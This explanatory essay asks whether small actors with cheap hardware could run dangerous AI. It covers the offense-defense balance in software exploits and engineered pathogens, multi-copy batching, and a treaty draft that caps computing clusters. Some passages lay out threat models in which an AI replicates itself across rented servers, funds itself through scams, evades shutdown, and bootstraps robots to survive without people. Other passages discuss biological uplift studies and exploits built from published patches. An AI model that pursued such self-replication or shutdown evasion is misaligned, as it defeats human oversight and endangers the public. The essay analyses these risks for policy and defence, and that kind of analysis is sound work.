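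Limited memory makes reversible computing harder on a small device. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) study a computer that can save only a few intermediate states. If it can save S states, it can complete at most 2^(S−1) stages of a calculation without erasing anything. Each extra saved state doubles the number of stages but nearly triples the number of steps. Reversible steps run at a practical speed also give off some heat, so a long calculation uses the least energy when the computer occasionally erases a saved state.

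Riedel thinks reversible logic isn't worth the trouble while chips waste thousands of kT per operation in other ways. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing reversible circuits, gives a reason to adopt it sooner. A circuit can recover the charge it used for a bit only by undoing the computation that produced it. Erasing the bit therefore wastes the full switching energy, which is much more than the Landauer limit.

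But saving energy this way takes time. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that running a reversible chip at half speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two such chips can do the work of one full-speed chip for half the power. A hundredfold saving at the same total speed would take a hundred times as many chips, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that each chip will also be larger than an ordinary one. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that cool, slow chips can sit closer together, which suits AI because its computations split easily into parallel parts. Reversible chips are more useful to a data centre that is short of electricity than to a phone, which has little room for extra chips.

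Reversible hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is far short of the hundredfold saving that would matter for small devices. The chip contained only simple circuits such as adders, Earley told eeNews Europe in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

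### Heat, stacked memory and weight

Weight matters mostly because small devices are hard to cool. Heat builds up throughout a chip's volume but escapes only through its surface. An H100 gives off 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres, so it needs a large heatsink and a fan or liquid cooling. A phone has to lose its heat through its case, which can't get too hot to hold.

Engineers can stack memory more easily than processors because most memory cells are idle at any moment, so the stack stays fairly cool. A stack of busy processors would overheat. AI chips already have stacked memory beside the processor, about 260 GB per chip in the DGX B300. Placing memory directly on top of the processor would shorten the wires further and reduce the 40 watts calculated above.

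A memory card that holds 1 TB weighs less than a gram, but reading all of it takes about an hour.

Cannell estimates that a machine equivalent to the brain could be about ten times smaller in each dimension, and so a thousand times lighter, at about 1.5 grams. Cannell also calculates that it would reach about 1,180 K if it could lose heat only by radiation. At 20 watts, it would give off about 3 watts per square centimetre, far less than an H100 does, so a good cooling system could keep it from overheating, though that system would weigh much more than the computer.

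Physicists have also worked out ultimate limits on computing for a given mass. Hans Bremermann divided the energy in a mass, mc², by Planck's constant and got about 10^47 bits a second per gram. By a similar argument, Seth Lloyd got about 5 × 10^50 operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. Reaching either limit would require converting the whole mass into energy for computing, and a kilogram contains as much energy as 20 million tonnes of TNT. These limits are more than thirty orders of magnitude above anything a phone could do without overheating, so they don't help estimate what small devices could do.

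### Which machines physics rules out

Physics does not stop a gaming PC or a laptop from running a human-level AI. If Byrnes's estimates of the brain's computing and memory are roughly right, a gaming card is already fast enough, and a laptop would become fast enough well before silicon reached its limits. Whether either ever runs such an AI depends on algorithms. A phone could probably do the arithmetic one day, but it would also need denser memory closer to the processor, or an algorithm that reads its memory less often.

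A one-milliwatt sensor cannot run the system Byrnes describes at human speed on any ordinary chip. With the extra factor of 100 that Byrnes hopes to save, the arithmetic would need only about 3 milliwatts at the ceiling. But reading 1,000 GB a second on one milliwatt would require memory 40,000 times more efficient than today's. A sensor could run only a much slower system, or one that needs far less knowledge.

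This limit doesn't apply to every embedded chip. A washing machine can draw 2,000 watts from the wall, but the chip inside uses very little power because it has a simple job. A manufacturer could put a phone's processor in the machine and easily cool it. Cost keeps the chips in plug-in appliances small.

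## Does a small attacker still matter when others have stronger AI?

Suppose Byrnes is right, and one gaming PC can eventually run an AI as good at science as von Neumann. The New Carlisle campus is already several million times as fast as a gaming PC, so its owner could use the same algorithms to run far stronger AI. Would the PC still be dangerous?

On the relative view, a small attacker would not matter when others have stronger AI. The attacker's AI has to get past defenders whose AI is better, so it is dangerous only if it exceeds what they have, a level of ability called a relative threshold. The blogger danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, comes close to this view in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. The post argues that frontier companies' internal systems are far ahead of open models and probably pulling further away, so the urgent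 task is to stop frontier development.

On the absolute view, some harms require only a fixed level of ability, called an absolute threshold, however strong everyone else's AI is. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, points out that better safety methods do not affect a model that people have already downloaded, and expects biological abilities to be as deadly in 2035 as they are now.

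### Who reaches a dangerous ability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens as training gets cheaper, whether through better algorithms or cheaper hardware. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fall like this has two effects:

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
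- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, so everyone's best model improves, including the leader's.

As algorithms become more efficient, a large AI company will be able to train a model with a given dangerous ability before a medium-sized firm can, and the firm before a hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist can do it, the large company's models will be far more capable. The company and its government therefore have a period when they know about the danger and few others can cause it.

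The length of the interval depends on how fast the compute requirement falls. By the same calculation used earlier for the gaming PC, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's compute trails by 6.3 years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, and by 1.7 years if it falls by a factor of 60. If the small actor's budget also buys 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, the 6.3-year lag shrinks to about five years.

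If budgets stay in proportion, the leader still has 1,000 times as much compute when the small actor reaches the dangerous ability, whatever the rate of progress. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare but doesn't make the small actor stronger relative to the leader. The lost time matters most on the absolute view, where a stronger AI helps little unless someone has used it to prepare.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only AI models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens the interval before others catch up. If a company publishes a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, that interval can end at once. This is why the best open-weight models trail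 the leading models by only a few months, as Raschka found, although they still need a server.

A lead in ability also matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so using much more computing power now improves accuracy very little. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, small actors can catch up completely. The leader could still run more copies of its AI, but that would help only if someone can defend against the harm.

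### Whether large actors would use their lead

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Byrnes accepts that larger machines will run smarter AI but doubts that their owners will use it to protect the world from everyone else's AI. The owners might fail to coordinate or might not try, or the attacker might have an inherent advantage.

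His example is gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Many people consider some of this work too dangerous, and governments have far more money and expertise than the laboratories that do it, yet they have not banned it. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that American rules on such research still had gaps in September 2026. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* adds that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to stop this research.

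The example shows that powerful institutions can leave a known danger in place for years. But some scientists defend the research as preparation for natural outbreaks, so governments may have disagreed about its value rather than agreed it should stop and failed to act. A ban also requires many people to agree, while a software company can fix its own product without asking anyone. Byrnes's doubt therefore applies most to threats that no single organisation can handle.

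The law could hold defenders back too. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a security company's AI may have little right to act outside its clients' computers, while a hostile AI is free to break into any machine. Defenders' legal access to money, staff and help from the authorities may partly make up for this. Pilz and colleagues point out that some defences would also intrude on the public. For example, an AI that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

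The relative view also assumes that the leaders can control their own AI. If they cannot, their AI is no use for defence. A responsible company might recognise this and refuse to deploy a model, but the access effect would continue, and someone less careful could eventually train a similar one.

### What makes a threshold absolute

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that determine whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. Several of them apply just as well to AI. One is whether a good defence exists, which depends on whether the weakness is superficial or part of how the system works. Another is the cost of putting that defence in place everywhere. A website's owner can change its code once for all visitors, but fixing a weakness in door locks means buying new locks for every building.

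A threshold is close to absolute if the following conditions all hold:

1. One success can cause a catastrophe.
2. Defenders cannot remove the weakness in advance.
3. The damage spreads faster than they can respond.
4. An AI of a fixed level supplies what the attacker was missing.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Even perfect instructions from an AI are not enough for someone who can't get the materials, so the same model could be above the threshold in a country with lax controls on them and below it in a country with strict controls.

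*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that if an attacker can win in a single area, and winning there is enough for a takeover, strong defences everywhere else are worthless. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers, but describes its ratings of the different areas as speculative.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects to giving technologies fixed ratings, drawing on nearly fifty years of research on military conflict, where a weapon's effect depends largely on how the two sides respond to each other. Missile defences, for example, can be destabilising. This is a good reason not to treat any threshold as permanent, because new defences could turn an absolute threshold into a relative one. The argument is less reassuring about an attacker who does not care about retaliation, because deterrence only works on someone with something to lose.

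The number of people who have the ability matters as well. Suppose 10,000 people can run a dangerous model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If better defences make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the chance falls to about 10% a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how a strong defence could help a lot and still not be enough.

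### Software attacks: a fix can reach every machine

Defenders with a better model can look for flaws in a popular browser before attackers can. The companies and developers with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Once the browser's developers have written a patch and users' computers have installed it over the internet, the flaw is useless against those computers, no matter how many attackers have AI. Shevlane and Dafoe say openness about flaws often favours the defender because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads easily.

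Installing the patch is the slow part. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that organisations delay updates because a faulty one can cause widespread outages and a good one may still require a restart. AI might therefore help more by testing patches faster than by writing them faster. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the whole process takes weeks or months at best and years at worst. Barry measured a lag of six to seven months for open-weight models in hacking, which is only long enough for the quicker cases.

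A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how much this helps by giving GLM-5.3 the fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, building web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing to build, while Firefox ships updates once a week.

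This weakens the relative view, because the attacker's model could start from what the defenders had already found and so did not have to be as good as theirs. However, attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which the developers have since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. The researchers make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

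Defenders do worst where nobody installs updates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts Chrome with the systems that run critical infrastructure, which can go unpatched for years or decades. An attacker needs only one old flaw in such a system, and a stronger AI elsewhere doesn't protect a machine that its owner never updates. The threshold for attacking Chrome rises as defenders improve, but the threshold for attacking an old control system may stay the same until someone replaces the system.

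The months after GLM-5.3's release offer some early evidence. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Then came "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that strained the teams who respond to them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by that view but is nervous about it, and now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. Lambert also notes that finding an exploit is only one step of an attack, since someone still has to get victims to visit a malicious page.

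So far this fits the relative view, because defenders came under pressure but coped after a dangerous ability became free to download. But two months without a disaster is a short record, and attackers may need longer to learn to use a new tool.

### Engineered pathogens: nobody can patch a body

The same steps work much less well for the defender if the weapon is a disease. Defenders cannot search the human body for weaknesses and remove them before an attack, and a vaccine usually protects against only one pathogen or a group of related ones. Defenders may not know which pathogen to prepare for until people fall ill. A six-month head start is worth less than it is for software, because much of the work can begin only after the attack.

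Better AI would speed up some of the work of developing a vaccine. But in 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, which also require trial volunteers and factories. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Researchers may also fail to find a vaccine, as they have for HIV after four decades of work. Pilz and colleagues think that even a very capable biological model might not easily find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model helped to create.

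Biology therefore comes closest to an absolute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, governments and developers now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

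The evidence is mixed on whether any model has reached the threshold. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

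In a randomised trial of laboratory work, however, language models did not make novices more successful. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the novices attempted five tasks over eight weeks, some with language models and some with only the internet. A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing the work.

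*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this explanation against the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models but much weaker evidence about current ones. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns against relying on inexperience for security at all. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), by contrast, stresses that test results are far from an estimate of real-world risk.

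Gounder describes five cases, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. The scientists were not novices, and the cases do not prove that any of them meant to build a weapon. Anthropic could block them only because the models ran on computers it controlled.

The largest companies build general-purpose models first, which gives society a head start in dealing with their dangers. Specialised biology models may not provide that head start, because some take far less computation to train. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A gaming PC could do that much computation in about five weeks. If a narrow model of that size ever had a dangerous ability, a small research group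 might be the first to develop it, possibly before any large company had seen the danger.

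## One machine or thousands of copies

Some harms may need only one capable AI, and more efficient algorithms could eventually let it run on a gaming PC. Others may need thousands of fast copies working together. In that case, better algorithms would not be enough to make the PC dangerous, because its owner could still run only a few copies while a large company runs millions.

### What 949 sessions did in a day

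In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a large group of agents, all running copies of its Claude Mythos 5 model, had searched 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found one next to a long run of repeated DNA, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic did not yet know what the new system does.

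*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude's search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. An agent made the discovery outside the main line of the search, when it noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) explains that human experts also find new systems this way, but cannot read through databases of this size.

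If every session had lasted the whole time, the search would have taken

949 × 21.5 ≈ 20,400 agent-hours,

or 2.3 years for one copy at the same speed. The true figure is probably much lower, because agents opened new tasks as they went along. All the sessions together used 215.6 million tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 can produce at most 133 tokens a second, so one copy could write that many in 19 days. It would be a much weaker model than Mythos 5, though, and might not have noticed the repeats.

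Credit for the discovery is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a Copenhagen scientist's objection that the finding matched work his team had shared with Claude. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the direction from the company's scientists as only "high-level". If the agents did benefit from earlier human work, the count of 949 sessions understates what such a discovery takes.

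### Work that can wait

A DNA database will still be there next month, so one slow copy could do the same search, unless a rival finds the answer first. An attacker can also search slowly for flaws in an industrial control system that its owner won't update for years. But Mozilla updates Firefox every week, so an exploit that takes 19 days to develop may no longer work when it is finished. An intruder inside a defended network may have only minutes to react.

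Some projects are too large for one copy even without a deadline. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents for three months to reconstruct the code of a commercial video game. At 133 tokens a second, one copy would need 119 years to write 500 billion tokens. The agents probably read many of these tokens rather than writing them, and reading is faster, but one copy would still take far too long.

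Extra copies help only with work that can be split up. If a share s of a job has to happen one step after another, n copies can speed it up by at most

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n).

If a tenth of a task has to be done in sequence, 950 copies of an AI finish it only about ten times sooner than one copy. Someone with a single machine may therefore be only ten times slower on such a task than a company running a thousand copies.

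The AI's tools may also need more hardware than the AI itself. In a project described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude models designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets. Anthropic gave them up to 12,500 H100-hours in a 48-hour session to run specialised programs that design and check proteins. A gaming PC would take between three and a half and fourteen years to do that much computing, however efficiently it ran the language model.

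### Batching: many copies for one reading

A chip that runs one copy spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. If several copies are running, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, which is called batching. Each additional copy requires more arithmetic, but the chip usually has plenty of spare capacity for it.

Each copy still needs its own context, which takes up memory and which the chip has to read separately. For n copies, the upper limit is

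total tokens per second = n × bandwidth / (size of model + n × size of one context).

The model and all the contexts also have to fit in memory together. The table applies this to the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (13.5 GB) on an RTX 5090, and to a model of GLM-5.3's size at 8 bits (750 GB) on the eight-chip DGX B300.

| Machine | Context per copy | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
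|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card | 1 GB | 1 | 123 | 123 |
| Gaming card | 7 GB | 2 | 65 | 130 |
| Gaming card | 1 GB | 17 | 59 | 1,000 |
| Eight-chip server | 5 GB | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |

Actual speeds are lower, and the context sizes are assumptions. The 7 GB figure is for an older design, and the 1 GB figure is for the recent designs that use the least memory. Shrinking the contexts therefore lets the same machine run many more copies, although it did not make the single copy on a home machine any smarter.

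Mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching. Each copy uses only part of the network for each token, but 250 copies working on different things use nearly all of it between them, so the server has to read nearly all of it.

The enzyme search averaged about 2,800 tokens a second. If Mythos 5 were about the size of GLM-5.3 and the published total covers most of the agents' work, a single server could have kept up with all 949 sessions. The gaming card running 17 copies could produce as many tokens as the whole search in two and a half days, though from a much weaker model.

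Sixteen copies of a good enough model can already do a lot. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. It could compile Linux, one of the largest software projects in the world.

Batching works only if all copies share the same parameters. Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning while it works, and if each copy learned separately, the copies' parameters would diverge. The eight-chip server could hold about 21 such copies if each had 100 GB of knowledge, his corrected estimate for a person. *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives*, an essay about a hypothetical future system, assumes that all copies receive what any one of them learns. That would let them share parameters, and a large population would also learn faster than a single machine.

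### How many copies each harm needs

Advising one person takes only one copy of a model. Even on a laptop, a small model writes faster than most people read, and someone planning an attack over several months can wait overnight for a difficult answer.

One copy of an AI model might be enough to break into one network, given a few dozen attempts. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten tries. If that rate held and each try were independent, 22 tries would give a 90% chance of at least one success. One copy could make all 22 tries one after another, but a real company might notice the first few failures.

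Searching for unknown flaws takes many more runs. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD used about a thousand. If one copy running alone took eight hours per run, it would need eleven months to finish them. A server running 250 copies at once could finish in about four days, even though each copy would run almost three times slower.

Exploiting a flaw in thousands of computers may require no AI. ILOVEYOU, a worm that spread around the world by email in May 2000, was a short script that ran the same way on every machine. An attacker needs many copies of an AI only when each victim requires separate decisions. If a fraud involved an hour's conversation with each of 10,000 people, 17 copies would need about 25 days, and 250 copies would need less than two days.

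### AI research and the cost of experiments

An attacker might also use a weaker AI to build a stronger one. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running. If a few copies could do this, a gaming PC might be enough to start the process.

In July 2026, METR, which tests how well AI models work on their own, compared the cost of using agents and people for this kind of research. It used a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR's agents started from a record of 86 seconds. After interviewing two leading contestants, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to cut the training time by each further 1%.

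Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. Two older models made no real progress and mistook random variation for improvement. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same gain. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Above those budgets, people did better than the agents.

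The exact figures depend heavily on the human estimate. If people needed $1,000 per 1% instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. More important here, each doubling of the budget gave the better models roughly the same small gain, so a thousand copies would probably have achieved much less than a thousand times what one could. The contest's maintainer also found that the agents mostly adjusted settings and rarely had new ideas. Stronger models released since then may do better.

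Experiments accounted for 70–90% of most agents' costs. Thirty-two H100s running for five days do as much computing as a gaming PC in one to four years. This suggests that a hobbyist could run the AI researcher at home but not its experiments. However, METR thinks its agents wasted many experiments. The two human contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, because they were short of ideas rather than computing power. A model with better ideas could therefore need much less hardware, at least for research on models this small.

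### AI that spreads by itself

An AI that starts on one machine might spread to others. Researchers call the ability to obtain computing power, copy oneself to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR studied this threat in 2024 and, according to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, concluded that such agents could earn substantial sums from scams and obtain many GPUs through illegitimate channels, and that authorities probably couldn't shut down well-hidden groups of them.

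Since then, open-weight models have become much more capable, and batching seems to make it easy for copies to cover their costs. If an eight-chip server rents for $40 an hour and runs 250 copies, each copy has to earn only 16 cents an hour to cover the rent. If the group earned enough to double its servers every month, it would have about a thousand after ten months. Those servers would draw about 15 megawatts, but if they were spread across many hosting companies, the group might look like ordinary customers.

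Stolen home computers are less useful for this. A model of GLM-5.3's size, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would need at least 12 RTX 5090s. If they were in different homes, the computation for each token would have to pass through all 12 over the internet. At 30 milliseconds per step, each token would take 0.36 seconds, and a 20,000-token answer would take two hours.

Commenters on *Algorithmic perfection*, a forum post, discuss a smaller model, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that spreads like the ILOVEYOU worm. At 4 bits per parameter, the smallest would be 3.5 GB, and a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second could send it in under half an hour. The best open-weight models, at about 1 TB, would take more than four days. But the smaller model might not be capable enough to survive. One commenter infers from METR's work that a model can replicate only if it succeeds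 half the time at tasks that take people 40 hours or more. In Mozilla's 2026 figures, even the best closed models reached only 8 to 12 hours.

METR gave lower priority to a separate test for replication and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. Barnett adds that an AI could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. For an AI that could cause such harm, he cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but he doubts that even these measures would be sure to work.

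### Surviving without people

To survive humanity's destruction, an AI would need to keep the power on and eventually make new chips. Byrnes imagines it starting with one server, a solar cell and one remotely controlled robot, which builds a second robot from salvaged parts. The two build two more, and so on. Twenty doublings would produce about a million robots.

Byrnes points out that the story works only if a robot's controller needs little hardware. Even the New Carlisle campus could control only about 70 robots if each needed 10,000 high-end GPUs, but it could control several million if a gaming card were enough for each. Simple movements might need even less hardware, since one AI could leave them to an automatic system and step in only when something went wrong. Chips wear out, though, and making more is among the most complicated industrial processes there are. More efficient algorithms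 would give such an AI more time to solve that problem, but it would still need new chips eventually.

### One capable system or the most computing power

Byrnes holds that one or a few AI systems as good at science as von Neumann could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a deadly new disease, partly because a disease spreads without the AI's help. The attacker can do the thinking slowly beforehand, and after that the number of copies of the AI matters little.

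The opposing view is that total computing power decides the outcome, because whoever has the most can run more copies of better models at higher speeds. A reader of *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives* finds a global threat from a single agent very implausible, arguing that even an exceptionally intelligent person working alone can't get far beyond existing knowledge. In the reader's view, the agent would have to gather data from the real world, which would become more noticeable as the effort grew, and it might lose control of any copies it made. The history of the atomic bomb offers some support, since von Neumann helped to design it but the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

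But most of those people built and ran factories, and not every weapon needs factories on that scale. Byrnes's view is therefore most convincing for harms that spread by themselves once started, provided the attacker can get the materials and do the laboratory work. Total computing power matters more when opponents can keep responding, as in a long cyber campaign, a race to build better AI or an attempt to hold power. In those contests, a gaming PC running 17 copies would face data centres running millions, and more efficient algorithms would help both sides.

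## A treaty draft that limits computing clusters, and how long its limits would hold

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous training could start by counting them. It would have to decide how many chips a person may own without reporting them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a limit of 16 H100 chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote their draft treaty for a world in which the United States and China have both come to fear superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

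### What governments would ban and register

The draft sets limits on the total FLOP of a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both the US and China must approve it on site |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft would let people keep using those models but bar anyone from training another with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and because they expect efficiency to improve before any treaty takes effect. The separate limit on further training matters for cases like GLM-5.3, which gained its hacking ability without a new base model.

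A second set of rules would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or one with more than 1,280 GB of total AI chip memory, to declare the chips and keep them at a monitored site. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private owners.

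A single new server, the eight-chip DGX B300, already exceeds the limit, since it is about as fast as 18 H100s and has 2,100 GB of memory. But the $91,100 desktop that can hold a compressed GLM-5.3 stays below the memory limit, so people could still run such a model on unregistered hardware under the treaty. Scher and colleagues focus on training because controlling how people use a finished model would require much more invasive checks.

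### How long the limits would last

Sixteen H100s working at 40% of full speed perform

16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the owner of an unregistered cluster could reach it with a year of training once methods become 500 times more efficient. That would take 5.7 years if efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and 1.5 years at the highest published rate of 60-fold. They also assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, which would shorten these times to 4.8 and 1.3 years.

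Someone could also link several unregistered clusters over the internet. The table shows how long the limit would then last, assuming that linking wastes no computing power.

| Linked clusters | Price of the chips (2025) | Efficiency gain needed | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | $5 million | 50-fold | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
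| 100 | $50 million | 5-fold | 1.5 years | 8 months | 5 months |

If linking wasted half the computing power, each date would come about eight months later at the slowest rate and two months later at the fastest. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to spot. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training.

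Linked clusters would count as one under the draft and so would be illegal, but inspectors would have to notice them. The memory limit is meant to restrict the size of the models that undetected linked clusters could train. In the most common method, each site holds a full copy of the model, so 1,280 GB per site is enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

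The limits on training runs would become outdated too. After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24, and developers could train it legally with the inspectors' approval. That gain would take 4.2 years at the threefold annual rate and 1.1 years at the 60-fold rate. After a 10,000-fold gain, the run would take 10^22 FLOP, and developers would not have to report it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a single H100 can perform that much computation in about four months.

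Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten any limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the permitted cluster would have to shrink by two-thirds each year to give the same protection. The limit would reach one gaming graphics card in three to five years, and governments would then have to decide whether to monitor personal computers.

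As with the gaming PC, these dates are for matching a 2026 frontier model. The limits would last longer if the first dangerous model takes more compute than that.

### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. For the 16-chip limit to hold for 20 years in this example, efficiency could improve by no more than

500^(1/20) ≈ 1.36 times a year,

which is below every estimate of recent progress except those most heavily corrected for bias or scale. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware.

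Another reason is that a single invention can reduce the computation needed by as much as years of steady progress would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of steady progress, and a similar jump could come with little warning. They also worry that a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute, as Byrnes expects of brain-like algorithms.

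Under the draft, governments would ban or supervise research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, new ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list.

A less controversial option would be to limit researchers' hardware but not their research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the experiments that introduced each one. Limiting researchers to 8 H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would have blocked only about half of the innovations. The draft's looser limit of 16 H100s would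 have blocked no more than that.

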